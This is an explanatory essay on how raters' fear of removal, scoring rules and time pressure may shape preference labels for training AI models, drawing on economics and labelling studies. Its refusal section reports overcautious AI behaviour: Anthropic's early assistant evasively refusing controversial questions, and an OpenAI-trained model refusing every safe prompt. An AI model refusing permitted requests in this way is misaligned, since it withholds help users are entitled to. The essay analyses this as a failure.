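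Many people are also risk-averse, which means they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average value. Suppose a platform paid a $40 bonus for an unusual label with an excellent explanation, and such a label had a 99% chance of winning the bonus and a 1% chance of ending in removal, which would cost the rater $3,480. On average, the rater would gain $39.60 and lose $34.80, for a net gain of $4.80. But someone with rent due may sensibly refuse the gamble, because losing $3,480 would hurt them far more than winning $40 would help. Liu and colleagues also assume that raters are risk-averse in their model of raters tested with golden questions.

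Research on stock analysts provides some evidence that the threat of dismissal discourages unusual judgements. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew this. They also issued forecasts later and revised them more often.

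This supports the theory only indirectly. New analysts may stay near the consensus because they know less, and following better-informed colleagues is a reasonable way to be accurate. Analysts can also read one another's forecasts, whereas a rater normally has to guess what the others chose, so following the crowd would be harder for raters. But a rater who disagrees with everyone has less hope of being proved right than a bold analyst does. A company eventually reports its earnings, while no later event shows which cover letter was better.

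### Attention goes to what the platform measures

A rater can also respond to a threshold by spending less effort on the parts of the job that don't affect the score, without recording any false preferences. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the classic analysis of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure.

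In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between two activities. The employer can measure one, at least roughly, and cannot measure the other. The worker's pay is

pay = αx + β

where x is the measured result, α is the reward for each unit of it, and β is a fixed wage. An hour costs the worker the same effort whichever activity it goes to. If α is above zero, an hour on the measured activity raises pay and an hour on the other one doesn't, so the worker puts all their time into the measured activity. This happens even when α is tiny. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer has paid for nothing.

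Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is the best contract in this case, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts in some hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. They use this conclusion to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but a builder who hurries to meet the date may neglect courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail.

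For a rater, the measured activity is matching the key or the reviewer. Unmeasured work includes spending ten minutes finding out whether the applicant really holds the certificate, when no reviewer is likely to check. Many raters earn an hourly wage, which resembles the contract Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, but a removal threshold makes next month's wages depend on this month's score. That restores some of the incentive the fixed wage was supposed to remove. This extends their argument, because in their model pay rises steadily with the measured result and nobody is fired for a low one.

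Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion also depends on the measured and unmeasured activities competing for the worker's time. They find that stronger rewards make sense when the two activities support each other. This happens when one answer is plainly broken, because the rater matches the key by reading carefully, which is the effort the developer wants. The conflict is most serious in close comparisons, where more research may lead the rater away from a hurried reviewer's opinion. Even there, a label from a rater who is only predicting the reviewer's opinion can have some value, because the reviewer's tastes may resemble those of many users.

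As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weaker ones. A platform could have one group of raters check facts under a strict score and another compare tone and style under a much looser one.

### Why some raters may not respond

All of these calculations assume that the rater knows the scoring rule, but few of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found their employer's metrics completely clear. In the three-step example, a rater who isn't sure whether near misses count should record a tie only if they think there is more than a 60% chance that near misses count. Two raters with the same opinion of the answers could easily guess differently about the rule, and one would record a tie while the other recorded a clear preference. Gneiting, citing work by Engelberg, Manski and Williams,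 notes that forecasters who aren't told what counts as a "best" prediction may also differ, with some giving an average and others the most likely value.

In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) used more than three years of interviews, records and observation to study freelancers on another kind of labour platform, which kept its rating formula secret. The freelancers felt controlled by their scores but couldn't adapt their work to criteria they couldn't identify. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen. If raters behave similarly, a secret score might affect who stays to label the data as much as it affects any particular label.

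A rater may also decide that the score has little to do with who gets removed. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people were "randomly let go" whether or not they had done a good job. Someone who believes this has no reason to record a safe answer, because it wouldn't protect them from removal.

Some raters care about getting the label right, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers took pride in shaping what AI systems produce. Suppose a conscientious rater would give up $5, two-thirds of the pay for a half-hour comparison, to avoid recording a judgement they think is wrong. With $3,480 at stake, they would still give the safe answer if the honest one raised the chance of removal by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

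Raters who have other ways to earn money lose less if they are removed, so they can accept more risk to label honestly. If the same rater could replace the lost work in two weeks instead of eight, removal would cost $870, and they would accept an added risk of removal of up to about 0.57 percentage points. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 45% of respondents relied only on their data job, 37% had one other job and 18% had two or more. A second job doesn't necessarily make removal much easier to risk, though, since 86% of all respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

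## Do raters hedge, or hide that they are unsure?

A rater who can't decide between the two cover letters can protect their score by hedging. If they record a tie or "slightly better", a reviewer is unlikely to call the answer badly wrong. This is the safer option on a platform that accepts near misses. If the platform requires an exact match, it is safer to choose one letter firmly and hide the doubt.

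The evidence that raters hedge or hide their uncertainty is indirect. Public datasets show how firmly raters chose, but rarely the rule the platform used to score them. The closest experiment studied freelancers who labelled images rather than compared AI answers.

### Ties and weak preferences in real data

One test is to compare paid raters with unpaid voters, such as visitors to the public voting site Chatbot Arena, who have no earnings to lose over an unusual vote. If paid raters chose ties much more often than these visitors, fear of losing income might be one reason.

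Comparing tie rates would be a weak test because fear of removal can raise or lower the tie rate, depending on the platform's scoring rule. Unless the researcher knows that rule, a difference in either direction fits the theory.

The two groups also do different jobs. Public voters usually write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, while paid raters judge answers to a stranger's request. A public voter who can't decide may close the page, but a paid rater usually has to record an answer. Suppose each group sees 100 pairs and can't decide on 30 of them. If the paid raters mark all 30 as ties, their tie rate is 30%. If the public voters skip 15 and mark the other 15 as ties, their tie rate is 15 out of 85, or about 18%. The rates would differ by about 12 points even if no paid rater feared removal.

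For some paid datasets, we can't compare how often raters chose a tie. For example, Wang and colleagues didn't let raters choose one, so each tie in their published data means that raters disagreed about which response was better.

The strength of the preferences is more informative. On the six-grade scale from -3 to 3, the combined labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" (-2 or 2), while those for multilingual prompts cluster near zero. Preferences for the first and second answer almost cancel out in every group, so the standard deviation roughly measures strength. It would be 2 if every label were "better" and 1 if every label were "slightly better". It was 2.04 for general prompts and 1.70 for multilingual ones.

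Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Translated's multilingual raters hedged more than the raters in the first three groups. Scale AI managed the raters in those three groups and may have trained them, openly or not, to give strong judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, and two models are more likely to give similar answers to a simple request. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker.

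Neither explanation fits all the data on its own. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their labels are nearly as strong as the general ones, with a standard deviation of 1.92. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia's previous preference dataset, the labels cluster near zero, as the multilingual ones do. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scale AI recruited the roughly 1,000 raters for HelpSteer2, which HelpSteer2-Preference extends. If Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, one company's raters produced both patterns. The prompts may still matter in another way, since it is often easier to tell working code from broken code than to choose between two decent essays.

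Raters trained to be decisive would report stronger preferences even if none of them feared removal. But if the reviewers who enforced that training also marked down weak preferences, the effect of the training would be hard to separate from the effect of fear.

Zhang and colleagues looked at individual raters' labels, before averaging, in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. The 189 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. A HelpSteer2 rater could therefore hedge by giving both answers a 3, without explicitly choosing a tie.

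Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one rater significantly preferred one answer while another significantly preferred the other. These pairs made up about 28% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2.

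HelpSteer2's raters weren't necessarily bolder. Giving one answer a 2 and the other a 4 may feel like a smaller commitment than clicking "significantly better", even though both count as a significant preference. The prompts and the number of raters per pair also differed. So two groups of paid raters can appear to differ greatly in how firmly they disagree, for reasons that may be unrelated to job security.

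The cases where raters took firm and opposite positions on the same pair are some evidence that not every rater always hedges. Such cases would be rare if every rater always chose the label that was easiest to defend. But these cases can't show how many of the firm raters were actually sure.

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the disagreements to find out what caused them. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth of each, and errors in 14% and 24%, respectively. A disagreement can have several causes. In one MultiPref example, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who didn't know how much detail the user wanted could honestly call that a tie. In the dataset, that tie would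 look the same as one from a rater who preferred the short answer but was afraid to say so.

### Raters who may no longer skip

A rater can also avoid recording a doubtful judgement by skipping the task. In December 2024, Google took most of that option away from the GlobalLogic contractors who evaluated its Gemini models. Their guidelines had told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor, who could have skipped a question about law. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) cites a TechCrunch report that new rules told contractors not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the expertise.

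Some of the contractors objected in internal chats. Google replied that raters do many kinds of work across its products and give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It added that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working.

The reply has some merit. A doctor can tell whether a legal answer is clear and well organised, and most people who ask legal questions aren't lawyers either. Unlimited skipping also has a drawback, because raters worried about their scores could skip every hard prompt and leave those prompts with few labels.

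Whether the new rule hides doubt depends on what happens to the notes. Suppose 20 of a rater's 100 prompts are outside their field. Under the old rule, they would rate only the other 80, but now they rate all 100 and add a note to those 20. If the notes stay attached, Google can ignore the rater's views on accuracy for those 20 and keep their views on style. If the notes get lost when someone merges the data, nobody can tell which 20 ratings came from someone who admitted not knowing the subject.

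Skipping was an ordinary part of the job, but the note the rule requires is a written admission that a reviewer may read. A nervous rater facing the 97% accuracy target that a GlobalLogic worker described might leave the note out. This is a guess about motives, since neither news report describes anyone doing so. The rule change is good evidence that instructions can make people rate what they don't understand, but not that fear can. Google's reply also leaves unclear whether any of these ratings were preference labels used to train a model.

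On open marketplaces, workers can refuse a whole job. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on using crowds to judge whether statements are true, reports a survey that asked crowd workers about studies that run over several sessions, including why they declined to take part. One of the resulting recommendations to researchers is headed "Workers Fear Performance Measurement".

If that fear keeps people away from scored tasks, some of its effect would never appear in the labels. The remaining raters would be those who felt confident and those who needed the work, and the second group would have the most reason to choose safe labels. But repeated academic studies differ from a job on Outlier, so this possibility still needs testing.

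### Giving up accuracy to look confident

The best experimental evidence on hidden doubt comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers with experience of data work through Upwork. He paid each worker $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". After the worker categorised each image, an AI system gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep the original or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

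A human resources specialist would score all the workers in the experiment, and 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job for $20. Almog told all of them that the specialist would consider only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI help. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

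Workers switched less when the specialist could see it:

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and one to two more wrong answers. Workers in the visible group spent around two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the hidden group's switches in a simulation, the gain from the AI's help fell to almost exactly the visible group's level.

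Almog explains the trade-off with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is below κ. If the worker expects the evaluator to penalise switching, the cut-off falls to

κ − λ

where λ is the expected penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. With κ at 0.85 and a penalty of 0.10, the worker switches only when less than 75% sure. A worker who is 80% sure therefore keeps an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

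The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for switching. When Almog rehired some of them to evaluate other workers' records, they deducted slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. They did this even though they earned more by favouring the workers who would go on to be most accurate. In the model, their scores imply a λ of about 0.36. A worker who expected a penalty that large would switch only when less than 49% sure.

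Almog also examined why workers had this fear. After the task, workers chose whether the public feedback on their profile would be about their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Only 11.9% of the hidden group chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they relied on the AI more than average. This suggests the workers whose reliance would be shown thought switching made them look unsure of themselves. But Almog had reminded these workers that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may have prompted some of their choices.

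The experiment shows that people will avoid visible signs of doubt even when doing so lowers their score on what an evaluator claims to value. A note admitting a lack of expertise shows doubt, and so does a tie if reviewers read it as indecision. Reassurance may not help much. Almog told some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they behaved no differently from the other workers whose switching was visible.

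Almog's study doesn't show what the threat of removal does. Nobody stood to lose an account or the $10, and the prize was a chance of one more short job. The images also had correct answers, so Almog could measure the harm directly. With preference labels, the harm could be just as large and nobody would see it. Copying an AI may also carry more stigma than admitting doubt, so the effect might not be the same size for raters who are unsure. Larger stakes could increase it, and Almog expects stronger effects in ordinary workplaces, where the criteria are less clear.

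### Labels with no opinion behind them

Raters may also give firm answers when they have no opinion to hide, even without a quality score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option changes survey results considerably.

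Ghafouri and colleagues order responses by how much they reveal about what the rater values. A non-attitude, which is an answer from someone with no opinion, reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, reveals something but may change next time. A genuine preference reveals the most and stays much the same across occasions and wordings, though it may not be fully settled. They add a fourth category, the measurement artefact, for answers that reflect a fault in the task or a misreading of it.

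Their tests all ask whether a rater answers equivalent questions in the same way. The simplest repeats an item later:

temporal consistency = repeated items with the same answer ÷ all repeated items

A rater who chooses at random between two answers will score about 0.5. Two scores out of 100 can count as "the same" if they are within 15 points of each other. The other tests change the wording, reverse the order of the two answers, or check whether a rater takes a similar position on related items. None of them can detect that raters understand the question differently if each rater applies their own reading consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test.

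Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is unstable, since it was about 55% in the same paper's robustness check, which used a much larger pool of pairs.

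In 44 of the PRISM cases, the rater had scored exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
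| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The sample contains only cases in which the rater had been inconsistent, so these numbers don't mean that more than half of all labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content when they sorted the cases. A rater might give the same greeting two different scores because of what came before it in the conversation, or because the first score was a misclick.

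PluriHarms compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. For those three, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently. With so few pairs, one unusual wording can change the percentage a lot.

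The most striking result concerns what happens when a developer leaves the inconsistent raters out. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = spread of scores within a theme ÷ spread expected in random groups of that rater's scores

where spread means the statistical variance. A value well below 1 means that the rater treats prompts on the same theme alike. Most raters averaged less than 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. The more consistent half scored content as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

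The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so a developer who counts all raters equally gets a more permissive dataset than one who keeps only the consistent raters. If the inconsistency were random noise, it would not shift the scores in any particular direction.

But less consistent raters aren't necessarily worse. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt an 80, while another gives mild cases a 20 and severe ones a 100. The first counts as perfectly consistent, while the second may score no better than random despite drawing the distinctions a developer would want. Part of the gap between the two halves may reflect how finely people grade harm rather than whether they have real opinions.

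The 18.6% figure also needs some care. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated votes by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't make clear how these counts produce 18.6%. With five voters, the majority on some closely split prompts could also change by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

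None of this evidence links inconsistency to job insecurity. In PluriHarms, age, education, income, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, but the researchers did not test whether raters feared losing work. Tiredness, careless reading, ambiguous wording and a change of mind could all produce the same pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains all of the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

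Fear of removal might make raters look more consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer because reviewers seem to like it will give the same label every time, and would pass a consistency test that an honest but undecided rater fails.

### Testing the scoring rule

None of these studies changes the scoring rule while keeping the raters and the items the same. Almog comes closest, by keeping the task fixed and changing what the evaluator could see.

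A direct test could use 300 experienced raters and 120 pairs of answers, divided into four sets of 30. Each rater would judge one set under each of four rules: no score, a small bonus for exact matches, removal from later paid work for too few exact matches, and removal with full credit for near misses. The researchers would rotate the sets so that every pair appeared under every rule, giving 9,000 labels per rule. Comparing the bonus rule with the exact-match removal rule would show how the threat of removal changes the labels. Comparing the two removal rules would show whether raters choose ties more often when a tie can't count against them.

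After each label, the researchers would also need to ask which answer the rater really preferred and how sure they were, and promise that nobody would score the reply. Raters who recorded a tie but privately had a clear preference would be hedging, while those who gave a firm label but privately had no idea would be hiding their doubt. Repeating a few pairs within each set would show how much raters vary when the rule stays the same, so that the researchers wouldn't mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of fear.

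University researchers might struggle to get permission for the removal conditions. Northwestern's ethics committee worried that Almog's public feedback could harm workers by revealing how much they relied on AI, and Almog eventually left out the information about AI use. A platform that already scores and removes raters could run a less risky test by relaxing its rule on near misses for a randomly chosen half of them and checking whether that half recorded more ties than the other.

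## Does fear of a bad score favour refusals?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, so raters often choose between an answer and a refusal. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Answer A lists the combinations that give off toxic gas and explains how to store the bottles safely. Answer B declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. Most people would probably prefer A because it helps prevent accidents, but a strict reviewer could see it as instructions for making poison gas.

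A rater can make a mistake by approving an answer that the reviewer considers harmful, or by preferring a refusal when the reviewer considers the answer fine. If the platform treats the first mistake as a serious violation and the second as a matter of taste, choosing the refusal is safer for the rater.

No study isolates fear of removal as a cause of labels that favour refusals. There is good evidence that some human labels have rewarded evasive answers, but other causes could explain those labels.

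### When the refusal is the safer choice

Let q be the rater's estimate of the chance that the reviewer will judge the helpful answer harmful. The rater loses H points for approving an answer the reviewer considers harmful, and R points for preferring a refusal to an answer the reviewer considers fine. The average losses are

choosing the answer: q × H

choosing the refusal: (1 − q) × R

The refusal is safer whenever q is above R/(R + H).

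Suppose a rater loses 20 points for approving a harmful answer and 2 for an unnecessary refusal. The cut-off is then 2/22, or about 9%. A rater who is 85% sure that the reviewer will accept the cleaning advice (q = 0.15) loses 3 points on average by choosing it and 1.7 by choosing the refusal, so they have a reason to refuse even though they think the answer is probably fine. Over 100 prompts like this one, they would choose the refusal every time, although the reviewer would have accepted about 85 of the answers. Raising the penalty for an unnecessary refusal to 5 points would move the cut-off to 20%, and the same rater would choose the answer.

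The difference is larger if a rater can lose their account over one serious violation. Suppose reviewers check one label in 20 and removal costs the rater $3,480, as in the earlier example. Choosing the cleaning advice has an expected loss of about $26, more than three times the $7.50 the rater earns for the task.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the penalties are unequal, because platforms generally keep their penalties private. OpenAI's instructions for scoring answers give that assumption some indirect support. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) includes a simplified rule for requests that the model should refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer with forbidden content gets 1, while a refusal loses one point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone. A reviewer using this scale would object far more to a rater who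 missed forbidden content than to one who missed a judgemental refusal. But OpenAI's policy also lists sensitive requests that the model should answer, such as classifying or summarising hateful text. A reviewer who follows the policy should therefore treat refusing these requests as a clear mistake.

### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early data

The best-known account of raters rewarding refusals comes from two Anthropic papers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Training then treated the other answer as better.

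Early on, many of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought a model could probably score very well on provocative prompts with a reply like "I can't answer that", which is also easy to learn. The data contained few examples of anything better, such as explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. Workers always continued with the worse answer, so the conversations moved away from good replies.

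In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that Anthropic's assistant often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful inputs, but attributed much of this to the instructions. Anthropic had asked workers only which answer was more harmless, and a refusal usually is, so workers who chose refusals were following the instructions.

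Fear of a low score is an unlikely explanation here because Anthropic didn't filter these workers by agreement. When its researchers later compared the workers' labels with their own, the labels matched only about 63% of the time. But the workers may not have known how Anthropic was judging them, so some could have chosen cautiously anyway.

For later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. The model trained to be both helpful and harmless then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues believe the new instructions caused this, although Anthropic had also switched to workers from another company, Surge AI. Even with the same workers, the result couldn't have ruled out fear, because a frightened rater and a conscientious one would both follow a new instruction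 if they expected reviewers to enforce it.

A later audit complicates the idea that the early labels favoured refusals. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations whose final answers Anthropic's harmlessness data treated as the better ones:

| Type of answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptable: declined for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
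| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Many winning answers were therefore failures rather than deliberate refusals. Preferring a meaningless reply to a toxic one is sensible, but a model trained on enough such choices may learn to favour useless answers.

Some of the prompts weren't harmful either, such as one worker's question about what the model would write with alphabet soup. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data and found that it could make them excessively cautious, to different degrees for different demographic groups. A model could learn to associate certain groups with caution from the choice of prompts, whatever the raters' motives were.

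Not all preference data favour refusals either. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost identical refusal rates, around 72% to 73%, among the responses raters chose and those they rejected. Raters could still have favoured refusals on dangerous prompts and compliance on harmless ones, because these preferences could cancel out in this average. Zhang and colleagues found that raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 often disagreed when comparing responses that included refusals, even when both responses were refusals.

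### How careful labels can still produce too many refusals

The mix of examples in OpenAI's safety data caused a more extreme problem. Raters who knew the company's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months scored four answers to each safety-related prompt. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on these scores refused every safe prompt in their test set.

OpenAI traced the failure to a shortage of badly scored refusals. It had asked raters to collect varied answers but hadn't told them how often to include a refusal of a safe request. Only a third of the data on safe prompts contained one, so the dataset had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The safety data made up 1% of the comparisons, but the imbalance was still enough to make the model refuse everything. The model would have learned to refuse too much even if the raters had scored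 every answer exactly as instructed.

The researchers then added refusals as examples of bad answers to safe prompts and trained a second model. In a human evaluation, it avoided unnecessary refusals on 84.7% of safe prompts, compared with 98.1% for a model trained only on helpfulness data. The second model gave no unsafe answers, while the helpfulness-only model did about 6% of the time. Some of the remaining refusals may reflect the raters' caution, but the comparison can't separate that from the effects of the instructions and the choice of prompts.

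Raters can also be sincerely cautious. Mu and colleagues warn that raters fall back on their own biases when instructions are vague. In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A rater could easily make that choice out of concern for the user, without thinking about the score.

AI systems that grade answers can favour refusals too. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated refusals made on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users did. An AI judge has no account to lose, so if a developer uses one to produce labels, those labels could favour refusals for reasons other than job insecurity.

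Developers also differ in how much they want their models to refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that proprietary models had stricter moderation policies and refused more often than open-source ones. This fits the view that refusal rates partly reflect company policy, which shapes the instructions to raters and the company's choice of training data.

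### How people with nothing to lose vote

Visitors to Chatbot Arena are also a useful comparison because they have no pay to lose. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that they don't need to register. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. A company's reputation for caution therefore shouldn't affect the vote much.

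Arena voters strongly dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the answers in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for normal answers. When matched against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 13%, and answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%.

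Two other studies found similar reactions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. Their judgements of what was ethically appropriate also depended far more on how the model responded than on the user's intent. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Explanations made occasional refusals more acceptable, but overall satisfaction was still slightly lower than among people whose system never refused.

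The difference between paid raters and Arena visitors doesn't show that fear makes paid raters favour refusals, because the two groups had different tasks and prompts. Arena visitors wrote their own prompts and presumably wanted answers, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies and had to compare how harmful those replies were. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that received ethical refusals in Pasch's data, and the rest included jokes and requests for help with cheating in video games.

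The flagged prompts give a somewhat fairer comparison. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won about one vote in five on flagged prompts and one in nine on the others. Voters were more willing to accept a refusal when the request looked harmful, but most still preferred the other answer. These voters chose to use the site, so they may tolerate risky content more than the general public does.

Arena users' votes also aren't a standard for what a safety rater should choose. *EvalTree* (2025) describes how these users vote between toxic answers and non-toxic ones, which are often refusals, as a flaw in the site's evaluation method. If paid raters accept more refusals than Arena users do, they may simply be applying a safety policy correctly. Researchers could measure the effect of fear by including pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers in the experiment on scoring rules proposed earlier.

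### When the rules allow more

A rater who follows the guidelines to protect their score won't always favour refusals. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces a September 2025 Guardian article by Varsha Bansal on new rules for people who rate Google's AI products. In April that year, the contractor GlobalLogic had sent raters a document about hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence and lies. Under the new rules, repeating such content was no longer a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't generated it.

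Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said the model could now repeat a racial slur the user had typed, but could not produce one itself. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception to its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI for cases, such as art or education, where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

Suppose a user asks for a translation of an abusive message. One answer translates it, including the slurs, and the other refuses. Before the change Sawyer described, a rater who approved the translation risked a violation. Under the new rule, the rater might think there is only a 2% chance that a reviewer will object. With the earlier penalties of 20 and 2 points, the rater would lose an average of 0.4 points by choosing the translation and 1.96 by choosing the refusal, so the translation is now safer even though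 the penalties haven't changed.

There is good evidence that the rules changed, because Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers and the Guardian saw the document. The article doesn't compare labels from before and after the change, or give the penalty for applying the old standard. One worker said she chose whichever of two responses better fitted the guidelines, then rated any violations. Other raters received the same cases, and those who disagreed met to settle on an answer. She said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. The final label could therefore depend on whether the domineering rater was cautious or permissive.

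These raters had reason to worry about their jobs, because GlobalLogic had been laying people off since the start of 2025. If that worry made them follow the guidelines more closely, they would have been more willing to accept answers that repeated a user's offensive words.

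## What do time limits do to the judgement behind a label?

A rater can quickly see that a cover letter reads well, but needs much longer to find out whether the applicant really holds the certificate. If a platform allows five minutes for the whole comparison, the rater may have to choose without checking, and that could change the label even if the rater isn't trying to please a reviewer.

Workers' accounts and platforms' policies are direct evidence that time limits exist and that slow raters can lose pay or work. The evidence on how rushing affects raters' comparisons is weaker, and much of it comes from experiments on other kinds of judgement.

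### How slowness costs money

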